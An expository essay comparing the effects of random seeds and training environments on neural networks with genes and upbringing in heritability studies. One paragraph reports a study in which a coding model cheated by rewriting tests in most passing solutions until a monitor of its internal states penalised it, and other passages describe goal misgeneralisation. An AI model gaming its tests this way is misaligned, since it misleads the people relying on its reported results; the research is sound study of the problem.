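In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) kept the feedback and asked how much of the difference between two kinds of agent was noise. The agents worked in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Each agent saw only part of a 7 × 7 grid and had 32 steps to pick up a red ball. One kind used an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from each step to the next, and the other used a simpler network without memory.

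Reveron-Fonseca trained both kinds from the same 30 seeds on the same 64 maps, then tested each agent on 64 other maps. Three further rounds of testing used the same weights but freshly sampled actions. The analysis splits the outcome of each attempt into

outcome = average + seed + map + seed × map + noise

and estimates the variance of each term with formulas like those given earlier for crossed designs. For the memory-free network, the published variances lead to two quite different sets of shares:

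| Source | Variance | Share between single attempts | Share between runs' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1% | 58% |
| Test map | 0.0911 | 37% | none |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 8% | 5% |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 54% | 37% |

Whether one attempt succeeds depends mostly on the map and on the actions the agent samples. A run's score averages 64 attempts, which divides the variance from noise and from the interaction by 64. Map difficulty does not add to the variance between runs because every run faces the same maps. The seed's share of the variance therefore rises from 1 per cent for single attempts to 58 per cent for run scores, although the agents are the same. Noise made up less of the variance between the LSTM's scores (16 per cent), and it made up 25 per cent of the variance in the gap between the two networks.

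These figures do not separate the effect of initialisation from the effect of the environment. The maps in the analysis are test maps, and all the agents trained on the same set of maps, so the effect of different training maps is unknown. The training seed also determines the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the sampling of actions, so its effect cannot be attributed to initialisation alone.

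A yes-or-no score was much noisier. Under this score, a run had "acquired" the task if its success rate reached 75 per cent at two consecutive checks. Resampling the actions with the same weights changed the score for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and noise accounted for an estimated 76 per cent of its variance. An experimenter would need 93 seeds to detect a 10-point gap between the networks with this score, but only 11 with the final success rate.

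The LSTM succeeded in 84.0 per cent of attempts and the memory-free network in 58.9 per cent. The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other, so the choice of seed does not explain the gap. But the networks also differed in ways other than memory of the grid. The LSTM was larger, and it could count steps, which is useful because the reward shrinks with time and the attempt ends after step 32.

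Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained a network without memory, the same size as the LSTM, and gave it the step number as an extra input. After longer training from 20 new seeds, it succeeded in 91.7 per cent of attempts on new test maps, compared with 95.0 per cent for the LSTM. In an exploratory comparison with ten seeds, a network of the same size without the step number succeeded in only 65.1 per cent. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from knowing the time. Running more seeds would have measured the original gap more precisely but would not have revealed its main cause.

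### How the environment changes the learned goal

The environment can also affect which goal an agent appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in a new situation but towards an unintended goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained this way runs to the end and typically ignores a coin in the middle. After training with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level, the agent went for the coin wherever it was.

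Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the environment in finer steps. In one of their mazes, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. They changed the proportion of training levels with the cheese elsewhere, using eight seeds. Ordinary training kept producing agents that went to the corner until this proportion reached about 10 per cent. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese, it was enough for about 1 per cent of levels to break the pattern.

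Rare exceptions may fail to correct the agent because they have little effect on its average reward. If the reward in a level is at most 1 and a fraction *α* of levels have the cheese elsewhere, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most *α* on average. With *α* = 0.01, it is within 0.01 of the best possible score, which may be too close for training to improve on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner maze, these methods worked even when exceptions made up only 1 per cent of the original mixture. They also create a second feedback loop, because the agent's behaviour now determines which levels it gets next as well as what happens within them.

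The study reports averages over seeds, so it doesn't show how much individual agents differed near the threshold. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined such differences in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most still navigated well.

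The agents probably differed because a computer image stores yellow as red plus green. An agent that learned to find the line by its green component would follow the green line, while one that used the red component would go to the gem. The training data fit more than one rule, as with the bracket strings of Li and colleagues. Among another 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

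The seed in this study sets both the initial weights and the maze layouts, so we cannot attribute the preference to initialisation alone. Separating the two effects would require training each initialisation on each of several fixed sets of layouts, and repeating this for several proportions of levels that distinguish the two goals, which neither study does.

### When the effect of a training rule depends on the body

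A training rule can change the data without changing the reward for any action. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained controllers for 100 simulated robot bodies to walk forward, with a reward close to their forward speed. They varied the rule for when a fall ended an attempt. Standard training ended the attempt when the robot's torso dropped below 20 per cent of its starting height, and Strict training ended it below 50 per cent. Reset-free training had no limit, so a fallen robot had to carry on from where it lay. They used three seeds for each body and rule, making 900 runs, and gave all the trained controllers the same test.

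The rankings of the bodies after Strict and Reset-free training had a correlation of only 0.21. Qiu and colleagues estimate that it would have been about 0.89 if seeds were the only source of disagreement. The cost of removing resets depended on the conditions in which an earlier evolutionary simulation had produced the bodies:

| Origin of the bodies | Reward after Standard | Reward after Reset-free | Average loss per body |
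|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 2.43 | 1.45 | 45% |
| Varied terrain | 2.30 | 2.00 | 16% |
| Pushing a box over varied terrain | 2.65 | 2.09 | 28% |

The effect of the training rule depends on the body, so the average loss across all bodies would be a poor prediction for either of the first two groups. The flat-ground bodies lost more than the varied-terrain bodies with all three seeds. Qiu and colleagues suggest that bodies evolved on rough ground cope better with awkward positions, but they did not test this explanation directly.

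The rules did not work as intended for some bodies. The torsos of the 28 shortest bodies could not fall below the Standard limit, so Standard training was effectively Reset-free for them. For 11 bodies, Strict training usually ended the attempt almost at once. Leaving out either group barely changed the low correlation or the difference between flat-ground and varied-terrain bodies.

The experiment cannot test every initialisation in every body, because bodies with different numbers of joints need networks of different sizes. It can show how the body and the training rule interact, but not whether an initialisation that suits one body also suits another.

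### Seed-to-seed differences in language models

Several papers from 2026 repeat a language model's reinforcement learning with different seeds. Besides *WinDOM*, these include *SD-Search* (2026), which trains models to answer questions using search, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains them to write code. *PRIOR* (2026) starts from two versions of one model, fine-tuned on different examples of tool use.

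| Experiment | Seeds | Spread in accuracy between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *SD-Search*, 3 billion parameters | 5 | standard deviation 0.8 points |
| *WinDOM*, three tests | 3 | ranges of 0.4 to 0.9 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7 billion | 3 | standard deviation about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32 billion | 3 | standard deviation up to 0.5 points |
| *PRIOR*, first starting version | 3 | standard deviation 1.08 points |
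| *PRIOR*, second starting version | 3 | standard deviation 0.19 points |

A spread of about one point is small for a developer who wants a 10-point gain, but not for one comparing methods that differ by a point or two. There are also too few seeds to say much about which set-ups are more stable. In *PRIOR*, one variance is 32 times the other, but with three seeds each, the ratio would have to reach 39 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

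*Correctness vs Efficiency* also shows that a change of environment can affect a model's behaviour without showing up in its accuracy score. It compared three rules for filtering the tests used in training. At 32 billion parameters, a strict filter and no filter gave almost the same accuracy, 61.7 and 61.6 per cent. But models trained with the strict filter more often failed by exceeding limits on computing resources, and this difference was larger than the spread between seeds.

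A pass rate likewise may not show whether a model solved the problems or cheated, for example by rewriting the tests. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to a coding model's reward, based on a monitor that checks the model's internal states for signs of cheating. Strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent. The environment also determines which kinds of cheating are possible, since a model cannot rewrite a read-only test file.

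Some seed effects are much larger than those in the table. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust an image in a model's prompt. On one task, three seeds gave accuracies from 68.4 to 83.2 per cent. Every run began with the same image, and the seed changed only the sampled answers and the order of the prompts. With two other training methods, accuracy on that task varied by no more than 1.6 points, so the size of the seed effect depended on the method.

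With few seeds, chance can also look like an interaction between two changes. *LocusRL* (2026) tested a change of reward in the game Connect Four, with and without a change to the agent's policy. With three seeds, the new reward raised the win rate by 1.7 points on its own but lowered it by 5.6 points when combined with the new policy. One seed accounted for the whole drop. In seven more seeds, the new reward's effect with the new policy ranged from −17 to +17 points and averaged close to zero.

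### The missing crossed experiment

Researchers have run crossed experiments on the reward rule for small agents. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) paired each of five reward functions written by a language model with each of five training seeds. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the choice of reward function appeared to matter more than the training seed. However, the intervals around the shares were wide, and there was again only one run per combination.

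No published experiment appears to have taken language models from several pretraining seeds and trained each one in several environments where it collects its own experience, so the effects of initialisation and environment have apparently not been separated for these models. The PolyPythias could supply the starting models for a small version of this experiment. A second set of runs, in which all the models learn from one model's recorded attempts, would help show how much of the initialisation's effect comes from each model's own choice of actions. The tasks would have to be easy, because the PolyPythias are small and a model that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from.

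## Where the comparison with genes and upbringing holds and where it fails

Geneticists have divided variation between genes and upbringing for about a century, and they have met most of the problems described so far. A network's training data can be compared to upbringing, but its random initialisation has little in common with a genome. The comparison works better when other parts of training take the place of genes.

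### How twins give a heritability

Heritability is the share of trait variance in a given population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. If *Y* is the trait and *G* a person's genes, the broad-sense version is

*H*² = Var(E[*Y* | *G*])/Var(*Y*)

Broad-sense heritability is the main effect of genes divided by the total variance, and the share due to the corpus is calculated in the same way. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the sum of the separate effects of individual genes and leaves out effects that depend on combinations of them.

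Nobody can measure E[*Y* | *G*] directly in people, because almost every genome occurs only once. Twins offer a way round this. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The usual model divides the variance into three shares that add up to 1: *A* for additive genetic effects, *C* for the environment that twins in one family have in common, and *E* for everything that makes them differ, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins should then be

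*r*(identical) = *A* + *C*

*r*(fraternal) = *A*/2 + *C*

The difference between the two correlations is *A*/2, so doubling it gives the heritability. If identical twins correlate at 0.60 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.40, then *A* = 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, *C* = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and *E* = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines the assumptions behind this calculation in his essay *Heritability*. One is that parents are no more alike genetically than any two people in the population. If parents are more alike than that, fraternal twins share more than half of the varying genes. If they shared 60 per cent instead of 50, the same two correlations would give *A* = 0.50 and *C* = 0.10. Another assumption is that gene effects simply add up. If the effects depend on combinations of genes, fraternal twins can be much less alike than the calculation allows. Correlations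 of 0.60 and 0.25 would give *A* = 0.70 and *C* = −0.10, but a share can't be negative, just as the negative variances that small crossed experiments produce are impossible.

The best-known assumption is that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Byrnes explains that this assumption fails only if people treat twins alike because they know the twins are identical. If parents treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, the treatment is one of the ways genes affect the outcome. Heritability therefore includes the effects of genes on how other people treat someone. In a society that mistreated red-haired children, genes for red hair would contribute to the heritability of any resulting harm.

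The model also assumes that genes have the same effect in every family. Suppose a gene raises a trait in some households and lowers it in others. Identical twins share both the gene and the household, so they share all of this interaction. Fraternal twins share the household but only half of their genes, so they share half of it. An additive gene effect produces the same pattern, so the formula counts the interaction in *A*. An interaction between genes and experiences that the twins do not share goes into *E*, because it makes even identical twins differ. Twin heritability therefore falls between the main effect of genes and their total effect.

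### Lewontin's crossing curves

Lewontin argued that shares of variance can't replace an analysis of causes, because they depend on the sample. To know what genes and environments do, one needs the norm of reaction, a curve showing how a given genotype turns out in each environment.

Suppose a plant of genotype 1 grows to 60 centimetres at 20 degrees, and 4 centimetres taller for each extra degree, while genotype 2 grows to 60 centimetres at any temperature. The two curves cross at 20 degrees. A botanist grows both genotypes at two temperatures and splits the variance in height:

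| Temperatures | Average height, genotype 1 | Average height, genotype 2 | Share of genotype | Share of temperature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 degrees | 40 cm | 60 cm | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 15 and 25 degrees | 60 cm | 60 cm | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 and 35 degrees | 100 cm | 60 cm | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The plants follow the same two curves in every row of the table, but the heritability ranges from 0 to 67 per cent, and the genotype that is taller at low temperatures is shorter at high temperatures. A reader can calculate every share in the table from the curves but cannot recover the curves from any one share.

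The same applies to networks, where researchers can draw the curves. They could train one set of starting weights on data with 0, 5, 10 and 20 per cent refusals, repeat this with other starting weights, and see where the curves cross.

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller replies that behaviour geneticists have always tried to explain variation between people, not how a trait develops, so they don't need to know the whole path from genes to behaviour. This is a fair defence of the statistic, though it means accepting Lewontin's main point.

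Another reply is that strong interactions rarely appear in human data. Byrnes cites a 2020 adoption study by Halpern-Manners and colleagues, which found that biological and adoptive parents had additive effects on how far children went in school. If the curves are nearly parallel over the range of ordinary homes, a heritability estimate from one sample should be a reasonable guide to similar samples. But such data cannot show what would happen in homes unlike any in the study, and most twin studies leave out families in severe poverty.

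Heritability is also useful for prediction. Byrnes reports that twin studies of adults in developed countries typically put *A* and *E* at about half each and *C* near zero, though he calls this a gross oversimplification. Someone predicting how anxious an adopted child will be as an adult therefore gains little from asking about the adoptive home. A developer predicting the next run's behaviour within a familiar range of data is in the same position.

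### Why interaction leaves only bounds

Lei, Shi and colleagues took up the problem of cause in a 2026 paper that is also called *Heritability*. They imagine replacing a person's genome *G* with another one, *G*′, drawn at random from the population, while everything else in that person's life stays exactly the same. Their counterfactual heritability compares the two outcomes:

*ξ* = Var(*Y*(*G*) − *Y*(*G*′))/(2 × Var(*Y*))

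The 2 is there because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. If genes and environment are independent, *ξ* equals

E[Var(*Y* | everything except the genes)]/Var(*Y*)

which is the total effect of the genes as a share of the variance. It includes the interactions that *H*² leaves out. For the plants at 15 and 25 degrees, *H*² is zero and *ξ* is 50 per cent.

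Different measures of heritability can diverge widely for yes-or-no traits. Lei and colleagues simulated a trait that appears when the sum of two genes and some noise exceeds a threshold. Narrow-sense heritability was 14 per cent, broad-sense heritability 30 per cent and counterfactual heritability 85 per cent.

The genes' share, *ξ*, is hard to measure because nobody ever sees the same person with two genomes. Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant, and half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers have some trait. The variant may do nothing, in which case *ξ* is zero. Or it may cause the trait in one kind of environment and prevent it in another, so that every person would have turned out differently with the other variant. In that case *ξ* is 100 per cent, as with the two matching coins. The data would be the same in both cases, so without further information *ξ* could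 be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

Measuring the environment can narrow the range. If the carriers with the trait all grew up in towns and the non-carriers with it all grew up in the country, the second story is right. Genes also can't account for more variance than remains among people in the same measured environment. But researchers rarely know every feature of the environment that matters, and Lei and colleagues stress that no real experiment can give two individuals exactly the same environment.

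A researcher can train a network twice from different starting weights, keeping the data, their order and the arithmetic identical to the last bit, and record both outcomes. With enough such pairs, the researcher can measure the total effect of initialisation, whereas a geneticist could only put bounds on the corresponding figure for genes.

### A seed is closer to developmental noise

Organisms inherit genetic information that natural selection kept because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A random seed carries no such information, since neighbouring seeds produce unrelated initial weights and no training run inherits a seed because an earlier run did well with it. The designer does choose the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, including its scale. That distribution is part of the design, as genes are, but the particular draw is chance.

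The closer comparison is with developmental noise, the differences between organisms that neither their genes nor their measured environments explain. In a twin study, this noise is part of *E*. Byrnes lists other parts of *E*, such as measurement error, lucky encounters and the roughly 360 mutations that separate an average pair of identical twins. Researchers have measured specific differences between siblings, such as their friends, teachers or how their parents treated them, and found that these explained almost none of *E*.

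Animals with the same genes show how much individuality can arise without genetic differences. In *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (2013), Freund and colleagues kept 40 inbred mice together for three months in a large enclosure with plenty to explore, and tracked each mouse with a radio tag. Over time, the mice differed more and more in how widely they roamed. Those that came to roam more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The mice shared an enclosure but had different experiences, because a mouse that explored a little more on the first day met different things on the second.

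Bierbach and colleagues removed most of these differences in experience in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017). They studied the Amazon molly, a fish whose offspring are clones of their mother, and isolated fish straight after birth in highly standardised tanks. The fish differed substantially and consistently in their behaviour, although the researchers had expected them to behave much alike. Fish with more social contact while growing up did not differ more. However, the tanks were only nearly identical, and tiny differences can have large effects. Changing one weight of an image classifier by the smallest possible amount can alter a tenth of its predictions. Something similar could happen in a fish, but nobody can run a same-seed control on an animal to find out.

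In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks classified images about equally well, but their middle and later layers represented the images in substantially different ways. Neuroscientists often use a single trained network as a model of the brain, and Mehrer and colleagues advised them to study several, as they would study several animals.

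### What takes the place of the genome

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Raising mice with foster parents of the other species gives a crossed design of genes and upbringing, and the fostered mice still dig like their biological parents.

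The genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each holding two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. A brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron has 100 trillion connections, and naming the target of each takes about 37 bits. The full list would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome. Zador concludes that the genome contains compressed rules for wiring the brain, and calls its limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck". The rules leave room for learning. A young rat forms a map of space the first time it explores outside the nest because the cells that make such maps are ready, but the map's contents depend on where the rat goes.

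In a neural network, the nearest equivalents of these rules are the architecture, the learning rule and the objective. They are compact, and designers keep the versions that work and reuse them in the next generation of models. Most experiments on seeds hold all three fixed, as studies of clones hold genes fixed, so a small effect of initialisation in such an experiment is not evidence that "nature" matters little in networks.

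Dániel Barabási, a neuroscientist at Harvard, thinks development can set more of the brain's wiring. In PsyPost's *Harvard scientists just revealed a remarkable fact about brain development*, he describes a calculation that development carries enough information to determine which neurons connect and how strongly, in human brains as well as simpler ones. As a test, he set out to show that the circuit behind a complex zebrafish behaviour can form without learning. His claim is compatible with the bottleneck if the wiring is regular enough for short rules to generate it, much as a few lines of code can draw an intricate pattern. A result from zebrafish cannot settle whether the claim holds for the human cortex. If it does, brains start with evolved weights, which makes a random seed even less like a genome.

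A pretrained model is another candidate for the counterpart of the genome, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain a lot of selected information. A tutorial at Harvard uses the comparison in the other direction and describes evolution as having "pre-trained" much of our circuitry. On this view, copies of one pretrained model fine-tuned on different data are rather like identical twins who grew up apart. But pretraining passes on what a model has learned, whereas animals do not inherit their parents' memories. Pretraining also has no bottleneck comparable to the genome. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights passes on 112 billion bits, nearly 20 times as many as the human genome holds. The weights also depend partly on the random seed used in pretraining, so treating the pretrained model as the genome counts some developmental noise as genetic.

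### Does heritability rule out a random start?

The same question arose about people in a debate over shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal about how human values form. The theory assumes that most brain circuits start out largely random and learn from experience, guided by a simple reward system that genes build.

Geoffrey Miller objected that this is close to the old idea that the mind is a blank slate. He pointed to twin and adoption studies in which nearly every measured value or preference is partly heritable, including political values at about 40 per cent, while the family home usually explains much less. The heritability of behaviour also tends to rise with age, even though people have had more experience by then. Brain scans of relatives show heritable differences in structure and function in all areas of the brain, including the cortex, where learning is supposed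 to start from scratch.

Byrnes, who had put forward a similar view of the cortex, replied that this view predicts heritable values. People may inherit different reward functions, and each person then gradually learns the way of life that suits theirs. A child with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas can't act on it before encountering such ideas, so the heritability of political views should rise with age. He also stressed that the view assumes only *local* randomness, so the large-scale layout of the cortex can be innate even if the fine connections start at random. An image network with random weights also has built-in structure, because each layer connects to the next and processes neighbouring pixels together.

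Other readers objected that heritability was the wrong statistic for the argument. Geoffrey Miller asked one of them for a better measure of genetic influence, and the reader had none.

The objection is still sound, because heritability measures whether genetic differences go with differences in the outcome, and genes can produce differences in the outcome by changing the reward, the learning rate or the layout of a system whose connections start at random. The twin studies count against any theory in which all people have the same innate rewards and learning rules. But they don't establish whether the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, and neither does Byrnes's reply, which shows only that a random start is possible.

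### Simulated twins

A simulation had already shown that behaviour can be heritable in networks whose starting weights are random. Kohli, Magoulas and Thomas (2020), in *Evolving Connectionist Models to Capture Population Variability Across Language Development*, bred populations of small networks that learned the past tense of English-like verbs. Each network had an artificial genome that set its number of hidden units (10 to 500), its initial learning rate and how sharply its units responded to their input. The populations included 50 pairs of identical twins, with the same genome, and 50 pairs of fraternal twins.

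To imitate differences between homes, Kohli and colleagues gave each pair of twins a shared training set drawn from 410 regular and 98 irregular verbs. For each pair, they drew a number between 0.6 and 1 as the probability that any given verb would be included. They counted the random starting weights and the order of the training examples as non-shared environment rather than as part of the genome.

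The networks with the best scores were more likely to become parents, and the process ran for 20 generations in three separate lineages. The twin formula gave these heritabilities:

| Lineage | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.4, rising | about 0.2, falling |
| 2 | fell from about 0.8 to about zero | fell from a high value to almost zero |
| 3 | fell from 0.6 to 0.2 | stayed at about 0.2 |

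Heritability fell overall because selection removed genetic differences. The genes still mattered, since a network needed enough hidden units to learn irregular verbs. The lineages differed because regular and irregular verbs benefit from different settings. The first lineage became better at irregular verbs and worse at regular ones, and the third did the opposite. The share of variation due to non-shared environment, which includes the starting weights, did not change reliably over the generations.

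The heritability estimates for any one generation are rough. With 50 pairs of each kind and correlations like 0.60 and 0.40, the standard error of a twin estimate is about 0.3, and some of the estimates by Kohli and colleagues fell below 0 or above 1. They chose the twin method because it gives a single measure of genetic influence, however many settings the genes control. With networks, training every genome on every set of verbs from every set of starting weights would be far more precise.

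### Networks trained on one child's home

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) varied the upbringing by training language models on transcripts of what 20 English-speaking families said around a young child. They trained a separate set of models for each family, using the same four model designs and five seeds. In one test, Zorro, the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With the design closest to GPT-2, an early language model, the family averages ranged from 49 to 60 per cent.

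We calculated the family's share of the variance in Zorro scores from the published averages and spreads, using the same correction for chance as when we compared corpora. The remaining variance is between seeds and includes any interaction between seed and family.

| Model design | All 20 families | Ten longest transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-2 mini, 39 million | 47% | 17% |
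| GPT-BERT base, 119 million | 45% | 16% |
| GPT-BERT small, 30 million | 27% | 42% |

Across all 20 families, the random seed matters at least as much as which family's transcripts a model is trained on. The transcripts range from about 1,000 to 726,000 tokens, and in three of the four model designs, much of the family effect seems to come from these differences in length. Among the ten families with more than 100,000 tokens, the differences between families in those three designs could be due to chance, and only GPT-BERT small still shows a clear family effect. Feng and colleagues conclude that families with similar amounts of speech can produce noticeably different models, but for grammar the evidence is weaker than the gaps between family averages suggest.

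Researchers have also learned little so far from the models about why children differ. Feng and colleagues tested whether the probabilities the models gave to words could predict when children learn to say them. The probabilities predicted this no better than a count of how common each word is.

The transcripts include the child's own speech, and the amount of it was among the best predictors of a model's scores, partly because longer transcripts contain more of everything. A talkative child gets more conversation, and may be talkative partly for genetic reasons. Talkative parents also pass on both their genes and their conversation. The learner and the environment therefore vary together in a family, and studies of children have to separate their effects statistically. With models, Feng and colleagues could separate them directly by training the same starting weights on every family's transcript.

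### Organisms choose their surroundings, and most networks do not

Animals and people influence what they experience next, as the roaming mice show, whereas a network trained on a fixed data set has no influence on the data it receives next. The effect of an animal's or person's genes therefore includes the effect of the surroundings they seek out or provoke. Reinforcement learning is the closest equivalent in machine learning, because a model's actions determine its later training data. The comparison with human development is more apt there than in ordinary pretraining, but an experimenter can still interrupt the feedback by training a model on another model's recorded experience, and no one can do the equivalent with a child.

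Plant breeding comes closest to a crossed experiment on networks, because breeders can grow many plants of one genotype in each of several environments. Lei and colleagues give the usual formula for the heritability of a genotype's average over *n* environments with *r* plants in each:

V_G/(V_G + V_GX/*n* + V_E/(*n* × *r*))

V_G is the variance between genotypes, V_GX the variance from their interaction with the environment, and V_E the variance between plants treated alike. If these are 1, 1 and 8, the heritability is 10 per cent for a single plant and 44 per cent for an average over four environments with two plants in each. Averaging alone accounts for the increase. It is also why the seed's share in the grid-world agents was so much larger for a run's average score than for single attempts.

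Even a breeder can't give two plants exactly the same soil, so V_E always includes both developmental noise and small differences in the environment.

A human heritability estimate describes a real population in the homes where its members grew up, so it has a definite meaning for that population even if it would be different elsewhere. Researchers who experiment on networks lack this advantage, because training sets are not drawn from a natural population.
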